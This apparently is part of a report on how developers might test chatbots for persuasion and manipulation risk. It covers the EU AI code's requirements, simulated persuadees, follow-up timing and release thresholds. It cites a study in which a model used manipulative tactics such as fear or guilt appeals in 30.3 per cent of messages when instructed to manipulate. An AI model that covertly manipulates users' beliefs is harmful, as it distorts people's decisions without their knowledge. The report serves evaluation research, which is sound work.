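| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* | Stated attitudes | Mostly neutral chats | Balanced stances and a reversed question, but no direct test | One month, for the first experiment |

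### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, but companies can choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

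Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to cases where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". An experiment in which a chatbot openly argues a side covers multi-turn conversations but not undetected influence.

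The code requires rigorous evaluations but leaves the design to the developer. Its examples of how to show that a result is accurate include a large enough sample, adequate statistical power and control of confounding variables. Results should also be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which a developer can support by documenting how the test differs from real use. Neither the code's definitions of validity nor its appendix on evaluations mentions placebo conditions, demand effects or follow-up surveys. The code lists human studies as one option, alongside others such as automated benchmarks and simulations.

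A developer could thus try to comply by using a model-to-model game, though it would have to defend the game as a guide to real conversations. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't set rules for controls or follow-ups either, and no other rule or standard seems to do so. Akbulut and colleagues describe standards in this area as "still nascent".

The code is more specific about elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers have to match what a relevant misuser could achieve. For persuasion, that should include the kind of retraining and prompting that worked in the *Science* study, so testing the chatbot only as the public uses it would not be enough.

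The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticised the section on manipulation as too abstract and wanted it to name concrete threats, such as fake calls that discourage people from voting. Developers would then know which scenarios to test, but not what the control group should do.

The Act also bans some manipulative AI practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. No ethical experiment could deliberately cause such harm, so researchers have to measure milder effects and argue about how those relate to the legal test.

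### Simulated persuadees

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. Researchers give it an invented identity, with an age, a political outlook and a starting opinion, and ask it to rate that opinion from 0 to 100. Another model then argues with it for several turns, and the researchers ask for the rating again. They can run thousands of these conversations overnight without misleading anyone.

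Simulations are most useful for studying what the persuader writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports using simulated users to test long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI measured how many of the model's messages complied with its safety policies, so it didn't need to know how a real user would have felt afterwards.

Conversations with simulated participants may be unrealistic. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial dialogues about policy, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. The researchers suspect that simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

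Counting manipulative tactics doesn't measure how much people change their minds. In conversations with human participants, the model used such tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Yet its effects on beliefs and behaviour were often similar with and without the instructions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. A developer who cut these tactics by two thirds might therefore not make the model less persuasive.

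Researchers would have to test the same models on both simulated and human subjects to find out whether simulated attitude change predicts human attitude change. OpenAI reports no such comparison for its games. The *Science* study is a good starting point because it already has human results for 19 models. If the simulated and human effects correlated at 0.6 across those models, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the simulation is useful for ranking models.

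A good ranking wouldn't be enough for a threshold anyway. Suppose three models move simulated people by 20, 30 and 40 points and real people by 6, 8 and 10. The ranking is perfect, but the simulated effects are three to four times too large. Researchers could correct for this with the formula

human effect = 2 + 0.2 × simulated effect

If a new model scores 60, the formula predicts a human effect of 14 points. But no model in the comparison scored above 40, and release tests matter most for models more capable than any before them.

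Simulated people can also show something like a demand effect, as Westwood's survey-taking program could. A model playing a voter in an obvious persuasion scene may produce the ending such scenes usually have.

Persistence is a deeper problem, because a conversation doesn't normally change the model. The simulated person's new opinion exists only in the text the model receives. If the researchers ask again a month later, that text includes every argument word for word if they kept the transcript, and none of them if they deleted it. They could delete half, or store a summary that gets shorter each week, but then they would be choosing the rate of forgetting themselves.

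Testers could also tell the model that a month has passed and ask what the person now thinks. The answer would be a prediction based on what the model learned in training about how people forget. Only follow-ups with real people can show whether the prediction is accurate, and those people would have spent the month hearing news and talking to friends.

### Release takes weeks, durability takes months

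Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is an appropriate time for a team to prepare, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods. A one-month follow-up alone takes longer than four weeks. The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far came five to ten months after the conversations. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards eight weeks apart, so a five-month follow-up begun when the first was published would have ended about three months after the second.

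Measuring the immediate effect adds little to the delay. With a residual standard deviation of 11, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 210 people per group, which an online panel can supply in days. A developer could use simulations to screen many versions of a model, then test the most persuasive ones on people against a neutral chat. This assumes that the simulation ranks models roughly as people would, because versions that score low with simulated voters would not be tested on real ones. Testing a few of those low-scoring versions on people too would show how often the screening is wrong.

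Human trials that measure persuasion only on the day don't show how long it lasts. The quickest way to estimate this is to multiply the immediate effect by the share that persisted in earlier research. If a new model moves people 15 points, and 36 to 57 per cent of that effect remains after one month, as in the policy studies, the remaining effect would be 5.4 to 8.6 points. At the 14 per cent share found in the longest follow-up, it would be 2.1 points after five to ten months, or 0.5 to 3.8 points allowing for uncertainty in the later effect.

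This assumes that the new model's effects fade like those of older models on similar topics. That assumption can be very wrong, since the effects in the conspiracy study barely faded in two months. Country may matter too. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the follow-ups on policies and candidates used British and American participants.

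For a release decision, though, a rough upper limit on the lasting effect may be enough. Suppose a developer would restrict any model whose effect after six months exceeds 5 points. A model that moves people 4 points on the day would pass immediately, unless its effect grew, as in the rare sleeper effect. A model that moves them 15 points would exceed the threshold only if more than a third of its effect lasted, and the interval for the share that lasted in the longest follow-up goes up to only 26 per cent. A model that moves them 25 points would exceed it if more than a fifth lasted, which the existing evidence can't rule out, so only a model like this would need a follow-up before release.

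The other option is to release the model and follow up afterwards. The EU code and Google DeepMind both provide for monitoring after release, and signatories of the code must restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable. Google DeepMind also expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms, which makes it easier to defend releasing a model before the results are in. But this approach works only if little irreversible damage happens in the meantime and the developer can still act on the results. If a company has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, it can't recall the copies.

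Ordinary monitoring is also unlikely to detect attitude change. The code's examples include user feedback, incident reports and public forums, but someone whose view of a tax has shifted by 3 points has no incident to report. Without a control group, developers also couldn't show that the chatbot caused the shift. They would do better to ask participants in the pre-release trial for permission to contact them again, and to resurvey them after one month and six months. The code also requires developers to give independent evaluators access to released models, so outside researchers could run similar trials.

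Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone in their trials immediately, with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. This was sensible after covert persuasion about health and money, but it makes those people unsuitable for a follow-up. A developer that wants to measure durability could add a separate trial on harmless topics and debrief participants later. The results would arrive too late for the model under test, but when the next model is due, the developer could use its own measurement of how much of the effect lasts instead of a figure borrowed from elsewhere.
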